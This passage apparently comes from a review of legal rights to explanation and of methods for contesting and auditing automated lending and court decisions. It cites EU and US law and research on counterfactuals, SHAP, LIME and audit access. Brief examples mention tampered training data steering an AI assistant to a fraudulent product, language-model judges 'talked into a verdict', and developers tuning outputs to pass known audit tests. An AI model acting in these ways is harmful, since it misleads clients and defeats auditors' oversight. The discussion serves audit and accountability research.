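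The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for credit the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will often apply instead. It also covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act. Diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device isn't listed, so Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation, although Articles 13 and 14 protect the doctor's understanding. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a bank's hand-made scorecard may fall outside it but still be subject to the GDPR.

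Most of this has yet to take effect. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help many applicants before December 2027.

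### Specific reasons in the United States

American law has a narrower duty that is much easier to trigger. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can request the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to do this. The duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a score was decisive.

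The lender must give the principal reasons it actually used. Writing that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or did not meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

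For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who just reached the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 15 for their credit record:

| | Income | Credit record |
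|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 15 |
| Average among those who just passed | 20 | 18 |
| Average among all applicants | 14 | 22 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (by 10 points) when compared with those who barely passed, but on their record (by 7) when compared with all applicants. So two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully emphasise different reasons, just as Shapley values change with the baseline. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. The toy lender's model has an interaction between income and record, so its designers would need another method, which the commentary permits if the results are substantially similar.

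The toy lender's refused applicant would get different information under each rule:

| Rule | Does it apply if an officer makes the decision? | Who has to explain? | What the applicant could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Only if the score was decisive | The lender, or the bureau that calculated the score | Which data the system used and how, perhaps with the result for a clean record |
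| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Yes, if the assessment involved automated processing | The lender | How the assessment worked and how it affected the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the decision relied on the system's output | The lender | What part the system played, and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | The lender | That the main reason was their credit record |

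On paper, European law entitles people to a fuller explanation than American law does. The American notice may contain only a few words, but an applicant can get it without going to court. The SCHUFA claimants still don't have an explanation more than three years after their letters. For someone who wants to reapply, a short reason soon after the refusal may well be more useful. But someone who suspects that the scoring is unfair needs to know the weighting, which American law doesn't require the notice to include.

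### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

None of these rules names a technical method such as SHAP or LIME. Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods could best meet the AI Act's requirements. They began with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and focused on those in at least ten of the surveys. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert on the team examined whom each article addresses, what it requires someone to explain and when, and used this to determine which properties an explanation needs.

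The ratings below cover five of the methods. DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once, and the decision trees are simple copies of an opaque model. "No false positives" means that the explanation includes only inputs that influence the output, and "no false negatives" means that it includes all such inputs.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Few features |
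|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

DiCE's low stability is a problem for lenders who want to follow the CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data. DiCE starts its search from random values, so two applicants with almost identical data might receive different advice about what would have changed the result. Both answers could be true, but the applicants might reasonably ask why the lender treated them differently.

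SHAP's top marks seem too generous for this purpose. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP these marks for exact Shapley values and note that approximations can be less faithful. But even an exact Shapley value can be zero for the input that kept someone from getting a loan, as it was for the toy applicant's record. An applicant contesting the refusal would surely call that a false negative.

The ratings are also partly subjective. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for first estimates, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. The ratings only compare the ten methods with each other. The researchers use them to calculate compliance scores, but warn that these scores don't prove that a method is lawful. They left out readable models that a lender uses directly, so their ranking doesn't compare SHAP with a scorecard or a short list of rules.

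A method's rating can help a developer choose a tool, but it covers only part of what Article 86 requires. All ten methods examine a model. Article 86 also entitles the applicant to know what role the model played in the decision, which a bank can learn only from its own procedures and the officer who handled the case.

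## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that the refusal was correct and tries to become a safer borrower, for instance by paying off a debt. An applicant who contests the refusal instead maintains that they would have repaid the loan.

When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they hoped these would support both recourse and contestation. A counterfactual helps with recourse because it gives the applicant a target. Wachter and her colleagues argued that it also helps people challenge a decision by revealing which facts mattered to it. Suppose a bank writes that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's debts had been below 40% of their income. If the debts are really only 30%, the bank must have the wrong figures.

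Two papers examine when such a challenge should succeed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, conclude that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors do not give a bank enough grounds to reverse a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but think the right one can support a claim of discrimination.

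### What it means for a decision to be correct

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a bank by its own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. They leave aside whether that aim is morally right. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The *normatively correct* decision about a person is then

$$d^* = y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. The bank cannot know $y$ in advance, so it relies on data $x$, such as income and credit record. Let $p(x)$ be the true share of people with data $x$ who repay, and let $\tau$ be the bank's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the one that the data warrant, is

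$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bank doesn't know $p$ either. It has a model's estimate $\hat{p}$, and the data on file, $\tilde{x}$, may contain mistakes. Its *actual* decision is therefore

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the toy lender's score estimates the chance of repayment. The refused applicant, who has income but no clean record, scores 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. If 45% of such applicants repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, even if this applicant would repay. If 70% of them repay, the refusal is epistemically wrong for the whole group, including those who would default.

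From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, here from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would repay | Overlooked facts about the person |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true data warrant approval | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
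| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for some case close to the applicant's | A surprising counterfactual or anchor |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some case close to the applicant's | A surprising LIME weight |

The bottom two levels give an applicant little to argue with, because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

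Freiesleben and colleagues trained an intentionally overfitted decision tree on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. It rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for a larger loan counted in the applicant's favor. The tree was correct on about 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct on about 70%.

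An applicant who finds this result absurd is applying the rule of thumb that people with nearly identical data should get the same decision. If the rule holds here, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the wrong decision could be the approval at 1,382, and then the applicant has no claim to a loan.

A numerical example from the paper, with one figure slightly adjusted, shows how this can happen. A lender uses a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, which we can think of as financial stability. The true chance of repayment is $x$, and the threshold is 0.5. The lender's model is badly wrong. It estimates the chance of repayment as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise, so the estimate rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0.

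| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stability, $x$ | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True chance of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Decision the data warrant | Refuse | Refuse |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant learns that a tiny improvement in stability would have brought approval, and rightly suspects a mistake. But the mistake would be approving the slightly more stable person, whom the lender should also refuse.

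LIME reveals even less. For someone with a stability of 0.6, the same model's estimates fall as stability rises, and LIME reports this with perfect faithfulness as a slope of −2. More stable people are in fact more likely to repay, so some of the estimates must be wrong, such as the 0.9 the model gives at 0.55. But everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 deserves a loan and gets one, so no decision near this person is wrong. If the LIME explanation were less faithful, the odd slope might not even come from the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if LIME varies the inputs independently, the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby whenever LIME's average squared error is below the variance of the contribution from the input with the odd slope.

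The rules of thumb can be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may come from irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less certain.

For anchors, the paper's conclusion seems too broad. An anchor for the refused applicant might be "long loan and low account balance, therefore refuse", while the applicant believes that large savings are always a sufficient reason to approve. When both rules apply, one of them must be wrong. If the savings rule is correct and the applicant has large savings, the refusal is wrong in this case. The paper's counterexample avoids this result by using a person to whom the competing rule doesn't apply. In practice, the applicant would have difficulty proving that the savings rule has no exceptions.

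### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One comes from the fact that a bank could have trained many models that perform about equally well. Rudin treats this as a reason to expect that one of the models is readable. It is also a reason to doubt individual decisions, because such models often make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

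Suppose the bank repeats its training procedure 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers it starts from. Seventy of the models refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If the applicant's data warrant approval, 70 models are wrong. If they warrant refusal, 30 are wrong. So at least 30% are wrong in either case. In general,

$$\Pr(\hat{d} \neq d) \;\ge\; \min\{\Pr(\hat{d} = 1),\ \Pr(\hat{d} = 0)\}$$

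where the probabilities range over the models that the procedure might have produced, and the applicant's data are accurate.

This bound describes the bank's procedure, so it does not mean that this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the data warrant refusal, all 70 models that refused are right, including the one the bank used. A 70 to 30 split seems a good reason for a loan officer to look at the case again, but a weak reason to approve the loan. The same argument would count against people whom the bank approved by a narrow margin, and they are unlikely to complain. Agreement among the models does not prove that a decision is right either, since 100 models trained on the same misleading records may all make the same mistake.

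The bank also has to choose the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise it could pick models whose outputs match its decision. It needs a fair number of models too, because with only two, the smaller share is either 0 or 50%. In this example, that share would average 21%, well below the true 30%.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

The case is simpler when the data are wrong. Suppose the missed payments on the toy applicant's record belong to someone with the same name. With a clean record, the applicant would score 0.8. Once the applicant proves the mix-up, the bank has to approve the loan or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want banks to show people the data behind a decision and let them run the model on a limited number of other inputs, which the researchers call *what-if* access.

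A counterfactual explanation can help people contest a decision, as Wachter and colleagues hoped. An applicant who is told "We would have approved you with a clean record" has evidence of a mistake if they know their record is clean. If their record is blemished, the same statement is advice on what to change.

A refusal can also be wrong when the data are accurate and the model is good. Perhaps the applicant missed payments only because their employer went bankrupt, and they have since found a permanent job. If $X$ stands for the data the bank uses and $E$ for the additional facts, these facts are *overruling evidence* when

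$$d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x, e)$$

New facts can justify a different decision from the one the data alone justified. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's data repay, but 75% of those who can also show a letter from a new employer do. If the applicant produces such a letter, the bank should now approve the loan, though its original refusal was reasonable given what it had. Similarly, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes.

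Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that if a bank uses all its information perfectly, additional evidence will not increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. As stated, the theorem requires an approval threshold of 0.5. Suppose 61% of a group of applicants would repay. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank approves them all and misjudges 39 in 100. New evidence then splits them into two equal groups, with repayment rates of 55% and 67%. The bank refuses the first group and approves the second, and now misjudges 44 in 100. It is still better off by its own standard, because a threshold of 0.6 implies that it considers a bad loan 1.5 times as bad as a missed good one. So the argument for considering all the evidence still holds, but it should weigh mistakes by how bad they are rather than count them.

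The bank has no statistics on most of what people might send in. An applicant who sends a letter has to explain why it changes their chance of repaying, and since applicants choose what to submit, the bank will suspect that they have left out anything unfavourable. There are also mistakes that nobody could correct in time. An applicant might look very unlikely to repay on all the available evidence, then win the lottery and repay the loan.

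Supporting these challenges costs the bank money, because it has to train extra models and answer letters. It may also have to reveal how its own model works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. They also argue that European data-protection law already gives people a right to much of this evidence.

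### Counterfactuals as evidence of discrimination

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if people can get evidence strong enough to start a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. This evidence only has to show a serious possibility of error.

Discrimination is the clearest case in which an explanation can show that a decision was wrong. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have offered an interview if the applicant had been white and everything else had stayed the same. The outcome then depended on the applicant's race, which may be sufficient grounds for a challenge by itself. The applicant doesn't have to show that the model is inaccurate, or that it treats a whole group worse on average.

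It also doesn't have to be the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In one of the paper's examples, Kenji would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer who disclosed only the first counterfactual would give him sound career advice but hide his grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote doubt that any single counterfactual can serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse depends on things people can change, whereas discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age.

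Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs where an algorithm considered applicants' personality test results, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Showing that a better result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it had little to do with the work.

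There are also serious practical obstacles:

- An employer can choose which counterfactuals to disclose, and has an obvious reason to leave out the damaging ones.
- Discrimination may appear only in combination. Being white or being a man might have made no difference separately, while being a white man would have. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.
- Many models do not use race as an input, so nobody can change it and run the model again. The model may still use a postcode that is closely correlated with race, but then the applicant has to argue that the postcode is standing in for it.

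A counterfactual can also show someone which facts to submit. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual that his diagnosis is relevant, as a kind of overruling evidence. However, thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction could still be right even if the model's reason does not apply to him.

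Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A mortgage applicant might happen to receive one that reveals a wrong debt ratio, but the bank could simply ask customers to check their records.

### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers argue that a bank should do more than send the applicant one counterfactual, and that people should be able to put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. They suggest that a case worker help people decide what to ask, much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about recent changes in their life.

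The disagreement is mainly about how much an explanation has to prove. The tree refused a German borrower whom it would have accepted for a slightly larger loan. This does not show that the refusal was wrong, so Freiesleben and colleagues would not reverse it. But if nearly identical cases should get the same decision, either the refusal or the hypothetical acceptance is a mistake. That is surely a serious possibility of error, so by Huang and Grote's standard the borrower should get a review. Their standard seems better for a first complaint, because the bank holds most of the evidence and an applicant should not have to prove the case before anyone looks into it. Proof matters more when the bank has to decide whether to change the outcome.

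They also differ on what can be wrong with a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the bank's own aims and deliberately leave discrimination to fairness researchers. A model that uses race may predict repayment accurately, so a refusal could be epistemically correct and still be unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore do not deny the claim that Huang and Grote defend.

A counterfactual about race can help people recognise a wrong decision because they already know that race should not count. When the rule is less familiar, the applicant may not recognise the wrong. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people also need justifications to help them judge whether an outcome is acceptable and choose a suitable way to contest it.

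### Explanations that discourage appeals

*Enabling contestation* (2026), a University of Amsterdam dissertation, points out that litigants may be unable to contest important evidence or arguments if nobody explains the AI tools involved. Judges across His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service in the UK now have access to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that AI is spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence about its effects on people.

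An explanation may also make people less willing to try. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on a scale with seven points:

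| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The participants became less determined to appeal, though on average they still leaned towards it. Trust rose mainly because people felt the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The participants were responding to an imaginary case, and people who had really lost a home or custody of a child might behave differently.

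If the ruling is right, this is a good result, because the losing side feels the court treated them fairly and avoids the cost of a hopeless appeal. But if the ruling is wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the ruling is right. The courts then have 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but ten more people accept a wrong one. The press release describes no group that received a mistaken ruling, so the study can't show whether explanations discourage justified appeals as much as unjustified ones.

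Explanations may discourage people from appealing decisions that are wrong. A general account of how the AI works would be the same whether or not the AI had made a mistake in this case, so it gives the losing side almost no help in deciding whether to appeal. It still reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. People can also feel respected even when the ruling is wrong.

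AI can contribute to wrong rulings. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found in tests that language models acting as judges "can be talked into a verdict". Someone who loses because the other side had a more persuasive lawyer would have good reason to appeal. To find out whether an explanation would help people recognise when they have good reason to appeal, researchers could plant an error in some of the imaginary rulings, such as the AI ignoring a document. A useful explanation would make people more likely to appeal against those rulings and less likely to appeal against the others.

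## What do auditors need?

A refused applicant sees only one decision and can rarely tell whether the system makes the same mistake with other people. Auditors can find out because they can examine many decisions. Before release, they test what the system might do. Once it is in use, they periodically check that it still works as it should, and if someone is harmed, they investigate what happened. Tomsett and colleagues point out that testing before release concerns outputs the system may produce in future, whereas audits and investigations concern outputs it has already produced.

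Routine audits can go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a bank's scoring model might lapse when the bank retrains the model or moves the approval threshold.

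### Records and replay

Suppose the toy lender's refused applicant complains a year later. From what Tomsett and colleagues write about investigators, we can derive four things that the bank should have kept:

- the decision, with the data and the score behind it
- the explanation that the officer and the applicant received at the time
- the version of the model that produced the score
- a way to run that version again with changed inputs.

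For a bank, storing the original explanation is simpler than recomputing it, because Tomsett and colleagues require a recomputed explanation to be identical to the original. That is difficult with LIME, which alters the case at random, and with SHAP, whose baseline shifts if the bank updates its reference data. The stored explanation is also evidence of what the officer knew, which matters because a better method might now reveal a flaw that nobody could have seen in the explanation on the officer's screen.

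The investigator needs to rerun the model to see what it would have decided if the facts had been different, for example if the record had been clean. This requires the version of the model that made the decision. If the bank uses one fixed model, it only has to keep a copy. But some systems learn continually from feedback, so two applicants on the same afternoon may get scores from different versions. A model that updates 1,000 times a day goes through 365,000 versions a year. The bank would have to store them all, or store every update and replay them in order up to the disputed decision. A bank that updates its model once a month needs only twelve copies a year, which is a good reason not to let a lending model learn continually.

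Systems built on language models are harder to replay. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note that the output may depend on random choices, retrieved documents, and unannounced updates by the provider. They call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings, and retrieved documents that produced it. Without this link, investigators may be testing a different model from the one that caused the harm.

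To illustrate the problem, Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier can inspect the training data, and links the behaviour with high confidence to examples that someone had tampered with. The firm has only its own logs and documents. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the assistant systematically gave harmful advice but can't determine why, and the supplier has already updated the model.

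In this example the supplier's finding counts against the supplier. A real supplier might be less forthcoming.

### Explanations from a party with something to lose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when the people who provide an explanation have an interest in its effect. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want explanations that reveal mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan does not want this, because the applicant might use the explanation to prove discrimination.

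The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one prediction about a person's income, and the methods didn't all rank the same input as most important. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Each method also has settings, such as how LIME weights nearby cases, and the bank chooses those too.

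A bank with two equally accurate models could also pick the one with the more convenient explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On breast cancer data, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one input, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none.

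Finally, the bank can choose the reference data. The toy applicant's credit record had a Shapley value of zero with one baseline and −0.4 with another. A bank that wanted to distract from credit records would prefer the first baseline, and its arithmetic would be correct. Günther and colleagues note that developers can even build models that produce harmless-looking explanations.

An auditor can't easily object to any of these choices, because nothing determines which explanation is right. Even with the source code and training data, the auditor could confirm that the bank computed SHAP properly but not that SHAP with this baseline was the right method. Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors who can query a system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by using their own data to compare approval rates for men and women.

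This seems right when an auditor is looking for faults in the model. The auditor can still use explanations as leads, computing them independently so that the bank doesn't choose the method. But sometimes the explanation itself needs auditing. If a bank tells thousands of applicants that they were refused because of low income, and the law requires the reason to be true, a regulator has to check the reason as well as the decisions.

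### How many cases would a check take?

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such a check needs. A consumer group, for example, might collect the decisions and explanations given to $n$ randomly chosen applicants, but be unable to submit its own queries to the model.

Here an explanation for applicant $x$ has two parts. One is a region $R_x$ of similar applicants to whom it applies, and the other is a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to predict the model's decisions in that region. Anchors have this form. LIME and gradients fit it too, with a linear rule and a region around the applicant, but Shapley values don't. If $f$ is the model, the explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

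$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

The auditor decides how much error is acceptable, say $\gamma = 5\%$, and wants to estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have at least that much error. The answer depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls within the smallest region an explanation applies to. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, every explanation applies to at least one person in 1,000.

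Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two margins of error that the auditor allows, one for $\gamma$ and one for the final estimate. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1/48 and $\gamma$ below 1/3. For any auditing procedure and almost any population, there are then a model and a set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate falls outside the margins at least a third of the time whenever

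$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed positive numbers. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of cases must grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. An explanation that applies to a tenth as many people then takes about ten times as many cases to check.

The reason is that an auditor can test an explanation only on other people in its region. If it covers one applicant in ten, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 people to test it on. If it covers one in 100,000, the same sample probably contains nobody, and finding 50 people would take about five million cases. Combining evidence from many explanations doesn't solve the problem in general, because the proof constructs models for which a few cases in a region give no information at all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that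 succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so locality is the main obstacle.

The region where a local explanation is accurate can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example, the population lies on three nested spheres and the model's decision alternates from one sphere to the next. Any linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Even SCHUFA's records on 68 million people would probably not contain anyone else in a region that small.

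Auditing explanations may be much easier with real lending data, because the theorem concerns the worst case and anchors for tabular data are chosen for wide coverage. The toy lender's anchor, *no clean record, therefore refuse*, applies to everyone whose record is not clean, so a modest sample would be enough to test it. But an anchor that passes could still mislead people in some other way, because the test only checks whether the rule matches the decisions in its region.

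Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who only pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy. They think the only solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model. For example, an auditor who can choose the inputs doesn't have to wait for similar applicants to turn up.

Cryptography offers a partial alternative for companies that want to keep a model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that ties the bank to one set of weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the bank then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that it computed the explanation from the committed model using an agreed version of LIME. In tests on small neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and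 a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. An applicant could therefore verify that the explanation belongs to the model that made the decision. The proof can't show that LIME was a good choice or that the model is fair, and a bank could still pick a model that suits it before committing.

### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. *Black-box* access lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs. *White-box* access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and *grey-box* access covers only some of the internals. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table adds two common situations, one in which auditors have only past decisions and one in which they also receive explanations from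 the provider.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | Error rates where outcomes are known, and differences between groups | How the system would treat anyone else, and which inputs it uses |
| Inputs and outputs | That a fault exists, and how the output responds to a change | Whether other faults exist, and where a fault comes from |
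| The provider's explanations as well | Whether they match the outputs | Whether the provider chose them to hide something |
| Weights and internal activity | What information the model holds and uses | Why the developer built it that way |
| Training data and documents | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew | Whether the documents match the system in use, unless the auditor can also run it |

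Outside auditors often have only a system's past decisions, so they commonly train a substitute model on those decisions and explain the substitute. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a journalistic audit of Amazon's product rankings using five substitutes with accuracies between 69% and 72%. The SHAP and LIME explanations changed with the substitute, so Amazon could dismiss any finding based on them as a product of the auditor's choice of model.

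Rawal and colleagues propose instead to measure how well each piece of information predicts the recorded decisions. Using this method, they found evidence that Amazon's rankings favoured products sold by Amazon, which explanations from the substitute models had missed. But the method still fits its own model, which can give weight to information the system doesn't use. For example, a postcode may predict refusals well only because it is correlated with income. The method is therefore better suited to finding patterns to investigate than to proving how a system works.

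Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers show how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues stress how much queries can miss. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

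One example is a chatbot that may flatter its users' political opinions. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations without flattery. An auditor with access to the internals can also test whether the network's activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, this is much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. In practice, though, a classifier may fail only because the auditor chose the wrong one.

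A recent experiment makes queries look more powerful than this. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others contained an implausible jump. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only queries and without being told about the flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes.

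Access to the weights added almost nothing when Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra write formulas for two neural networks. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it did not.

The AI auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three types of flaw found all 24. The models had only 25 inputs, and the mistreated subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients. Queries therefore seem to be enough to find common faults in small models built on tables of data. Casper and colleagues worry mainly about rare failures in much larger systems, which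 this experiment didn't test.

Judging a system's answers can take more work than obtaining them, for instance if a doctor has to assess each one. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to shift most of this work to the model's owner. Suppose the owner claims that 98% of the answers are acceptable, and the auditor wants to detect a misstatement of size $g$. The owner evaluates a number of cases proportional to $1/g^2$, and the auditor rechecks a number proportional to $1/g$. For a misstatement of one percentage point, that means 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, each multiplied by some constant.

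Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. How much access auditors need can also depend on the stakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that queries and minimal information may be suitable for a minor update, but recommends more access when a new model is much more capable. Even deep access has limits. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet reach their highest level of assurance, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

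### When several organisations hold the records

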